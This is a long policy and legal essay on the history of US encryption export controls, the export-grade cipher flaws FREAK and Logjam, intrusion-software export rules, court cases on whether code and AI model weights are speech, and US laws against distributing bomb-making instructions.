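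In late 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. The staff who handled the licences moved too, so exporters doubted that much would change. For the next two years, a company could export 56-bit products fairly freely if it promised to develop key recovery, a new name for escrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as an attempt to use the export process to influence what companies built. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that Netscape and Digital Equipment were among the companies that accepted. In June 1997 Netscape and Microsoft also got permission to sell 128-bit software to banks abroad for financial transactions.

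The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after Deep Crack had broken DES in 56 hours. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which seemed to cost no more to build or run. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late".

American officials also tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 they persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries that coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to exempt mass-market encryption only if it used keys of up to 64 bits. But each member could decide how to apply the agreed controls. European governments then learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected was used for commercial spying, and became keener on strong encryption.

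By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration agreed to loosen them before the full House could vote. Vice-President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced in September that key length would no longer be a major factor, and the new regulations came out on 14 January 2000. That July the administration stopped requiring licences for exports to the European Union and several other countries, after the EU had liberalised its own trade in encryption.

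Diffie and Landau give several reasons for such a complete reversal. Internet commerce needed encryption. Open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and change, came from loose groups of programmers in many countries, so officials had no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the export rules discouraged companies from making that software secure.

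The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists the requirements that remained: a government review before a product went on sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. Products for protecting large communications networks, the main target of American interception, also stayed under tighter control. Anyone who posted open-source encryption code online had only to notify the department. Diffie and Landau doubted that even this requirement was constitutional, and saw little point in it because the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. In 2021, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended the notification requirement for code using standard cryptography.

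### Foreign products

Critics of the controls had long argued that foreigners who could not buy American encryption would get encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999), a survey from George Washington University, provided their best-known figures. The team updated an earlier database by searching the web, reading trade publications and asking on mailing lists. By May 1999 it had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that supported keys longer than the 56 bits of DES.

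Some foreign firms won business by selling stronger encryption than the export versions of US software offered. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A committee advising the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in a tenth of Brokat's revenue or less. Baltimore Technologies, based in London and Dublin, sold an add-on that gave 40-bit browsers a 128-bit connection.

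Volunteers could avoid American export law by writing encryption software abroad. Weeraman (2026) recalls in *Because We Can* that the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada, wrote its encryption outside the United States and invited foreign cryptographers to help. American contributors reportedly crossed the border to work on the code.

These examples show that a determined user abroad could get strong encryption. The total of 805 is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because Hoffman and colleagues counted products, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with ten million. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition campaigning against the controls, also partly funded the survey, and two of the survey's authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption products.

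A product's label also did little to guarantee its security. Wolfe (1998) argued in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* that foreign encryption was as good as American encryption or better, which was true of the underlying mathematics. But the National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for a sample of foreign products and found a British program that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were safer. The company behind the earlier database had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed.

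Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the earlier survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, after governments again began asking for access to encrypted data. They collected suggestions from readers of Schneier's security blog and searched app stores and online lists. They found 865 products, 546 from outside the United States, and said they could have found dozens more. They also noted that projects can easily move between countries. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in at least three countries continued it in their own versions.

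Schneier and colleagues concluded in their 2016 survey that a law requiring weakened American products would mostly affect innocent users, since a careful criminal could switch to a foreign one. They seem right about what a careful criminal could do at the time. They also write that the 1999 survey had shown that export restrictions did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption products. Neither survey can show that, because we can't tell from either how many products would have existed without the controls, or how many people would have used them.

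### What the controls cost American companies

*Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (S.F. Examiner, January 1996) reported a study forecasting that export controls would cost American companies up to 30 per cent of $200 billion in expected computer sales in 2000. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, had sponsored the study.

In April 1998, the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, produced another estimate, which put the loss from the White House's encryption strategy at no less than $35 billion over five years. This included losses to companies that kept using expensive private networks because they did not trust the internet. The lead author described the estimate as the first systematic calculation from outside the technology industry, according to Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. McCullagh (1998), in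 *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reported the institute's upper figure of $96 billion and wondered whether the study was more than somebody's best guess.

The main difficulty was deciding which sales depended on encryption. A business may refuse to buy a computer without encryption, even though few people buy one for that feature. The National Research Council noted that the affected market could be as small as specialised security products, worth several hundred million dollars a year, or as large as all hardware and software that might include encryption. It also warned that American companies would not automatically win foreign markets if the controls ended.

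Lost sales overstate the harm to the economy, because the workers and capital that would have made those goods can make something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, published in 2000, put the direct loss from American export controls on all kinds of goods at between $500 million and $14 billion in the years just before. The companies probably did lose business because of the encryption controls, as Brokat's success suggests, but the $60 billion figure is not a reasonable measure of the economic damage.

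### FREAK and Logjam

Another harm from the export controls appeared only in 2015, fifteen years after the government had given up the key-length limits. When a browser and a website start a secure connection, they first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s, websites had to support weak "export-grade" ciphers to serve foreign browsers. Many operators never disabled them, even though modern browsers no longer requested them.

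In March 2015 researchers at Inria, a French research institute, and Microsoft announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could alter its opening messages so that the website offered a 512-bit RSA key, the old US export limit. Because of a bug, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the key. Breaking it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. At the time, more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's public site, still supported export-length keys.

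In May, an overlapping team reported Logjam, a similar weakness in the way many websites used Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key. This time the fault was in the protocol itself rather than in particular browsers. About 8 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Many of them shared the same 512-bit prime, so after a week of preparatory computing the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

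The weak ciphers were there because of the export rules, though the people who maintained the software share the blame for leaving useless options in place for so long. Neither flaw is known to have led to a large attack. But a weak mode that a government requires for foreigners can outlast the law, and in 2015 the weak ciphers exposed American users just as much as foreign ones.

### Did the controls buy time?

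Officials never expected to keep encryption from everyone. If they wanted to delay its routine use, they may have succeeded for several years. Even so, people often describe this history as a simple defeat for the government. Weeraman writes that the limits "bound the law-abiding and nobody else", and expects restrictions on AI models to do the same.

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, although Diffie, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, opposed the controls. The National Research Council also thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of all information technology sales, and few foreign firms offered ordinary software with encryption already built in. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA could not find any general-purpose program with encryption from a foreign manufacturer.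 Many separate encryption programs were available, but people had to find and install them, and most did not. The FBI told the council that the controls may well have slowed sales of encryption inside the United States too.

By early 1996 Netscape was selling a browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans, but most foreign customers had to wait until 2000 for the same thing. The delay was therefore roughly four years for people who relied on the browser's built-in encryption, and much less for those willing to install PGP or Baltimore's add-on. Major foreign governments faced no delay because they made their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice. The controls probably had their greatest effect on smaller companies and poorer governments, which the council thought less likely to develop their own encryption.

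It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The National Research Council pointed out that Americans were not using much encryption either, although they could legally buy encryption of any strength. This was partly because the export rules had weakened the products sold to them, but also because many people did not think about security.

Encryption spread slowly after the US liberalised its export controls in 2000, which suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle and that this second reason mattered a great deal. Diffie and Landau, writing after the liberalisation, still described the share of the world's communications protected by encryption as minuscule. They blamed the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the lack of benefit until nearly everyone used it, as well as political opposition. Apple and Google did not announce encryption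 by default on their phones until 2014.

The controls probably delayed ordinary users' adoption of strong encryption by a few years, to the NSA's benefit, though an unknown part of that delay would have happened anyway. The agency has never published what it learned from the messages it could read because of the delay, so it is impossible to weigh the gain against the harm to everyone else's security. The delay also depended on a handful of American companies, bound by American law, supplying most of the world's software. Foreign suppliers such as Brokat and OpenBSD were gradually making those companies less important.

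### Controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

In December 2013, Wassenaar members extended export controls to another kind of security software. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The members agreed to require licences for systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", broadly code that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs, and for the technology for developing such code.

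Security researchers routinely write code of this kind because it is often the only way to prove that a flaw is real. When BIS proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Under the proposal, a researcher might have needed a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. Explaining the flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office could have been a deemed export. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. HP pulled out of running a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because it was difficult to get licences in time.

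BIS withdrew the proposal, and American officials reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and they narrowed the software control to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It lets companies and researchers send most security tools to most countries without a licence, but keeps tighter limits on sales to certain foreign governments.

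## The encryption court cases and whether model weights are speech

Phil Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued over the encryption export controls of the 1990s, arguing that the controls violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Their lawsuits led to the slogan "code is speech", which opponents of restrictions on open-weight models still use. If publishing weights counts as speech, the US government needs a much better reason to forbid it than to stop a shipment of machine parts. But the rulings were narrower than the slogan suggests, and none of the cases involved anything like model weights.

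### How American courts analyse a speech claim

A judge first has to decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity. Almost any act can express something, so when someone claims that conduct is speech, the Supreme Court has often asked whether the person intended to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it. Burning a flag at a protest meets that test, unlike dropping one into a fire by accident.

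The government can still restrict speech that the First Amendment covers, but the justification it needs depends on what the rule targets. If a rule singles out a topic or an opinion, judges apply strict scrutiny, under which the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few rules survive this test. If a rule targets something other than the message and burdens speech only incidentally, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not burden speech much more than that aim requires. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a state banning images of cannabis from public service announcements, which would be content-based, while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral.

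Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which restrict speech before it is published. For an outright ban on publishing, they often use a test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which allows a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A licensing system is a milder kind of prior restraint, and courts may accept one if it limits officials' discretion and gives applicants prompt review by a judge.

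### The encryption and DVD cases

Karn's case concerned the difference between a printed textbook and a disc holding the same source code. Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, ruled for the government in 1996. He assumed that the code was speech but decided that the export rule did not target its content, because officials did not object to the ideas in the code and were worried only that a disc would make it easier for foreigners to encrypt their messages. The rule therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which it did. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing, and the case ended without a higher court ruling on the speech question.

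Bernstein was more successful. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper describing the method. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein won in the district court and again in May 1999 before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

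Two of the panel's three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, with much the same defects that Justice Department lawyers had identified in 1978. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), a Supreme Court filing that reproduces a recent ruling on the subject, shows that this holding did not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The Bernstein panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas.

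The Bernstein opinion also has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, but the government loosened the export rules before those judges could rule. Other courts have often cited the opinion anyway because they found its reasoning persuasive.

Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on a website to show how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The Bernstein panel had looked at how cryptographers actually used their code, but for the Sixth Circuit it was enough that programmers could use theirs to communicate. Even so, the court called for intermediate scrutiny, which would take account of what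 the code could do. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The decision still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

The fourth case concerned copyright. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in source code and object code. Film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. In 2001 the Second Circuit appeals court agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post it.

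The judges in Corley's case reasoned that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer, and only sometimes protects what a program communicates to an ordinary user. They accepted that it protects code, including object code, that one programmer can read as a message from another. But the law applied to the program because the program could unlock a DVD, regardless of what it might communicate to a reader. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny to the law and upheld it.

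### Files for 3D-printed guns

The latest dispute over code concerns files for making guns and gun parts with a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including those for a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down, using the same arms-export rules that had once covered encryption. Defense Distributed sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the rules during the case because of the public interest in national security. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication.

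In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal. The legislature then made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except licensed manufacturers, digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, challenged the law. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and two neighbouring states, unanimously ruled against them.

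Judge Cheryl Krause wrote in the Third Circuit's opinion that code can be speech but that courts should not assume it is. They have to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a function, with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that nobody means as a message. She instead compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, more like a compass than a book.

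Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain which files the New Jersey law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The lower court had invited it to add these details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether New Jersey may ban them if they are. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even judged that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if judges find the code expressive enough.

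In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit has broken with the Sixth Circuit and with a broader consensus among appeals courts. The petition is advocacy, but the conflict with the Junger decision is real, since Krause explicitly rejected its reasoning. A federal judge in Florida adopted the five-part test within two weeks. The latest filing on the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) docket is New Jersey's 25 November brief opposing the petition. The justices have not said whether they will hear the case.

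### What "code is speech" leaves out

The judges in Karn's, Junger's and Corley's cases all chose intermediate scrutiny, and Karn and Corley lost even though the judges accepted or assumed that their code was speech. Bernstein's is the only one of the four cases in which an appeals court struck down a restriction, and that opinion no longer counts as law. People who rely on the slogan often overstate these results. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, asserts that courts have consistently found code to be protected speech and that any prior restraint on publishing it must pass strict scrutiny.

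Code can be speech, but the government can often restrict it anyway because of what it does. Mark and Scher list several later examples. In 2008 a federal judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, although the engineer had argued that code is speech. Courts have also repeatedly upheld the law used against Corley.

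### Do weights express anything?

Rozenshtein's main argument against protecting weights as speech is that people do not use them to talk to each other. The article prints a toy model's source code next to its numerical weights. A beginning programmer can follow the code, but even an expert can't interpret the weights, and a real model has billions of them. The only way to learn what they do is to run the model or analyse it with other software. On this view, weights are much closer to object code than to the source code that Bernstein wanted to publish.

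In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, applied this argument to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required the developer of a very large model either to certify that the model lacked certain extremely dangerous capabilities or to take precautions that would probably have ruled out an open release. The three added that no human writes weights either, because an automated training process produces them. Weights therefore fail both parts of the test for expressive conduct, because nobody designs them to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at them would understand one.

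Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct, not speech. Mark and Scher agree about the weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, read and discuss. If so, the government could restrict a file of weights far more easily than a paper explaining how a developer trained the model.

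But people cannot read most digital speech in its raw form either. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) gives the examples of the marks on a CD and the pulses in an optical fibre, which mean nothing until a machine decodes them. A photograph stored as a list of numbers is still a photograph. Rozenshtein also claims that courts have avoided protecting object code, but the Second Circuit included object code when it held in Corley's case that code can be protected speech.

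Still, a photograph decodes into one picture that somebody chose to send, while the same weights can produce praise of a politician for one prompt and an attack on the same politician for the next. Paradis accepts that a language model does not usually convey a distinct idea the way a sentence does, but replies that the Supreme Court has never required this. The Court protects music without words, for instance.

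Paradis goes further and argues that a language model's weights are "pure speech", so laws aimed at the models themselves should face strict scrutiny. Paradis would give less protection to the algorithms that run a model, because they are instructions, which is almost the reverse of Mark and Scher's view. But the weights are data that represent a huge body of human writing, and developers make many deliberate choices about which writing to include. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on those of its liberal rival MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive.

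This is the best argument for treating weights as speech, and it would be hard to answer if a law told developers which opinions to include in their training data. It is less convincing against a ban on releasing models that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the ban would apply equally to the Fox News model and the MSNBC model if both had that capability. Language models also differ from newspapers and social media feeds, where readers see the items the editor selected, because they generate new text that the developer has usually never read.

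### Kerr's padlock and the work of researchers

Supporters of open weights also say that publishing a model is the best way to explain it to other scientists. The law professor Orin Kerr's 2000 objection to the Junger decision applies here too. He argued that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to somebody and let them take it apart, and that the best way to teach bank robbery is to rob a bank. If an object counts as speech because it conveys information about itself, then everything counts as speech. Krause relied on this argument in the gun case.

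Kerr's objection works well against the argument that weights are speech because people can learn from them how the model works. It does not address Paradis's view that weights express something about the world beyond the model. It is also weaker when applied to source code than to padlocks, since programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it.

Digital rights groups have emphasized science more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, calls the case a landmark that established code as speech. A joint comment to NTIA in 2024, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla, warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In its own comment, CDT (2024) said more cautiously that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. The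 Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict publishing and using open models.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, may help the case that weights are speech. Arguments that depend on nobody being able to read weights will weaken if researchers get better at it. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model. But even if researchers could read weights completely, that would not mean anyone had written a message in them, just as a broken bone is not speech even though a doctor can learn a lot from its X-ray.

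The research matters more for the Third Circuit's questions about who is communicating with whom, and why. A scientist who sends weights to a colleague for analysis is using them much as Bernstein's fellow cryptographers used source code. A company that posts a chatbot for the public to run has a weaker claim to protection. But the same download serves both purposes, so a court that protected the scientist might have to let everyone else have the file too. The government could avoid this by allowing vetted researchers to exchange restricted weights, although people outside the scheme would still have grounds to object.

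### The people who use the models

Users may have a better claim than developers. Salib argues in a separate law review article that an AI model's output is not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues instead that the output is speech in its own right.

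Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the game consists of object code, and that a ban on releasing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. But Rozenshtein replies that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without receiving the weights. That kind of access suits somebody who wants help with an essay, but it is little use to a hospital that cannot send its records to another company, or to a researcher who needs to examine the model itself.

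### If a court treated weights as speech

If Congress banned the release of any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and a court decided weights were speech, the government would argue, as the film studios did against Corley, that the law targeted what the model could do. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think intermediate scrutiny would then apply and that a well-designed law would survive it. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted road safety and energy conservation as important enough aims, so preventing mass deaths should easily qualify.

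The developer would reply that the law was really about content. Testers judge a language model largely by the text it produces, and a model that writes out instructions for a weapon fails because of what that text says. Mark and Scher admit that a court might agree and apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an aid group from training designated terrorist organisations, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The government did not have to show that the organisations were about to attack the United States. Paradis also points out that national security laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny.

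Mark and Scher expect this reasoning to work better for the risk of biological weapons than for the risk of humans losing control of AI, which a judge may find too abstract. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic about the government's chances in general, arguing in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

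The availability of foreign models could weaken the government's case even under intermediate scrutiny. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will directly and materially reduce it. If anyone can download an equally capable model from China, a ban on American releases may silence the American developer without making an attack much harder. Officials would have to show that the American model offered more help than existing ones, or that the delay caused by a ban was worthwhile.

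Some rules would probably fail under any of these theories. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that a law banning AI systems from criticising the government would be unconstitutional. They also doubt that California could have rejected all developers' safety certificates without reading them, or set standards that it knew nobody could meet.

### Speech safeguards in a licensing system

Congress does not have to wait for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the answer unclear and proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection, though they think the courts will probably not extend it to weights.

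Mark and Scher take four safeguards from earlier Supreme Court cases on licensing speech. Officials must have clear standards for granting a licence, they must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The State Department's encryption controls of the 1990s had none of these.

For standards on model weights to be clear, the law would have to name the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them in advance. An official could not then refuse a licence because a model's answers embarrassed the president. A firm deadline for decisions would matter a great deal to developers, because if open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, a six-month review could take up most of the time in which a new release is useful. But testers also need time, and a short deadline might lead officials to refuse a licence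 whenever they were unsure.

The burden of proof is the hardest of the four to apply to AI. SB 1047 would have required developers to certify that their models were safe, and Mark and Scher favour requiring companies to demonstrate safety, as drug makers do. If weights are speech, the government may instead have to prove that a model is dangerous. NTIA observed that this evidence may become available only after a release. One compromise would require developers to run the tests and hand over the results, and the government to show that the results justified a refusal.

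These safeguards have drawbacks. A judge might have to hear secret evidence about how a model could help build a weapon, and a developer could use the appeal to delay a justified ban. The safeguards may also be unnecessary, since the Supreme Court does not require all of them for content-neutral permits, such as those cities issue for events in parks. And they would not save a law that restricted far more than it needed to. But a fair licensing system should have most of them anyway, and including them from the start would make a court less likely to strike down the whole system after years of litigation.

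### What remains undecided

No court has decided whether model weights are speech, or which level of scrutiny a ban on releasing them would face. The Supreme Court has never settled the question even for ordinary software. It might do so in the gun case, but it could also decline to hear it, or hear it only to decide whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

In a current AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to a commentary from LawAI, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law but warned that xAI might well win in the end, and the company has appealed. Because the case is about required disclosure, a ruling would not settle whether a government can stop a developer from publishing a model.

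All these decisions apply only in the United States. The First Amendment does not stop the French or Chinese government from banning or encouraging open releases, but it could affect what Americans do with foreign models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened their right to receive it. If the US government banned American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, the companies could argue that the ban violated the same right. They would first have to persuade a court that what they receive from a model is speech.

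## Laws against publishing instructions for bombs and drugs

American courts may disagree about whether model weights are speech, but a bomb manual in plain English clearly is. Congress has still made it a crime to share such instructions in some circumstances, and Britain makes it a crime just to possess them. The instructions remain easy to find in both countries.

### What the Justice Department found in 1997

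In April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people at a federal office building in Oklahoma City. Within hours, according to a news report at the time, someone had posted directions on the internet for building a similar bomb. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed a ban on distributing such information for criminal purposes. In debate recorded in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), she said that the Senate had twice approved the ban unanimously and that House and Senate negotiators had twice removed it. In 1996 Congress asked the attorney general to study the subject first.

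Officials tried to find instructions themselves for the resulting study, the Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997). The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and other weapons, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Some were underground manuals that joked about the victims. Others were respectable, including a government handbook on blasting and a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland. A ban on the underground books would have left much of the same information available in the respectable ones.

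It was harder to show that the manuals had caused crimes. Police often found them in bombers' homes, but that did not prove the bombers had used them. Investigators found *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a manual first published in 1971, at the home of Walter Moody, who had murdered a federal judge with a bomb. In a few cases the link was clearer. A group in Oklahoma was following a manual to build a bomb in 1995 when the FBI arrested its members, and a suspect in Kansas admitted copying Moody's device from an article in *Reader's Digest*.

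Between 1985 and June 1996, federal investigators recovered instructions from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings. The FBI counted more than 9,700 bombings from 1990 to 1995 alone, according to figures republished by the National Academies Press. Internet instructions were therefore found in a tiny share of known cases, although the police do not catch every bomber and the 30 cases exclude instructions from printed books.

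The number of bombing incidents nearly quadrupled between 1984 and 1994, but the Department of Justice acknowledged that it had "no empirical data" on how much of the recent increase came from easier access to instructions. The internet does not appear to have been the main cause. According to FBI figures, bombings doubled between 1990 and 1992, when few Americans were online, and fell in 1995 as the web was spreading.

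The department also knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. About half included sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, but nobody had built a working nuclear weapon from published information. Building one also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is much harder to get than published instructions.

### Why the ban depends on intent or knowledge

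Justice Department lawyers advised against a general ban because they expected it to fail in court. The Supreme Court has rarely let the government punish people for publishing truthful information they obtained lawfully, especially if it is already public. Congress did not want to outlaw encyclopedia articles on explosives or the training that manufacturers give their customers. As long as those sources remained available, a ban on other manuals would do too little good to justify the burden on speech.

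The First Amendment does not protect someone who uses information to help with a particular crime. An architecture professor may show students the blueprint of a bank, but someone who gives it to robbers to help them is aiding a robbery, even if it came from a public library.

The existing law on aiding a crime applied only if somebody went on to commit the crime, and conspiracy required an agreement. A person who taught a would-be bomber might therefore escape punishment if the police stopped the plot in time. A bookseller who knew what a customer was planning but did not care might also escape it.

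Feinstein's draft would have closed these gaps, but it covered anyone who knew that the information would "likely be used" for a crime. Any publisher of a book on explosives can foresee that some reader may misuse it. The department proposed punishing only people who wanted their information to help a crime, or who knew that a particular recipient intended to use it for one. Congress passed the ban in August 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18, and the Congressional Research Service credited the study with helping it pass.

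The federal law in TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 842* covers teaching people how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing such information by any means. Paragraph (A) applies to a defendant who intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, even if they have no particular recipient in mind. Paragraph (B) applies to a defendant who knows that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime, even if the defendant doesn't want the crime to happen.

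In either case the defendant is guilty even if nobody builds a bomb. The department had suggested covering all federal crimes and many state ones, but Congress limited the law to federal crimes of violence. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

### Rice v. Paladin

While the department was preparing its study, a civil lawsuit raised the harder question of whether a publisher who sells to everyone can be liable for a reader's crime. In 1993 a contract killer named James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired Perry in order to inherit the boy's money. Perry had bought the book *Hit Man* by mail from Paladin Enterprises and followed some of its instructions for committing and concealing a murder. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the killings.

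Paladin wanted the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds without a trial. For that purpose it agreed, among other things, that it had marketed the book partly to criminals and had intended them to use it to plan and carry out murders for hire. It did not admit knowing anything about Perry's plans. The district judge ruled for Paladin in 1996, but the Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in November 1997, holding that the First Amendment did not prevent the relatives from suing. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before the trial. It paid the families several million dollars and stopped selling the book, but the text soon appeared online.

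A publisher would normally deny any such intention. Paladin argued that it also sold *Hit Man* to novelists, police officers and people who enjoyed reading about crime. The case settled, so no jury decided what the company had intended. The Justice Department had expected intent to be difficult to prove against publishers, though it thought that a book's stated purpose or marketing aimed at criminals could help prove it.

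### The few prosecutions under section 842(p)

The best-known early defendant was Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website called Raise the Fist. According to CounterPunch's *The Strange and Tragic Case of Sherman Martin Austin* (2003), he pleaded guilty under paragraph (A) and began a one-year prison sentence in September 2003, at age 20.

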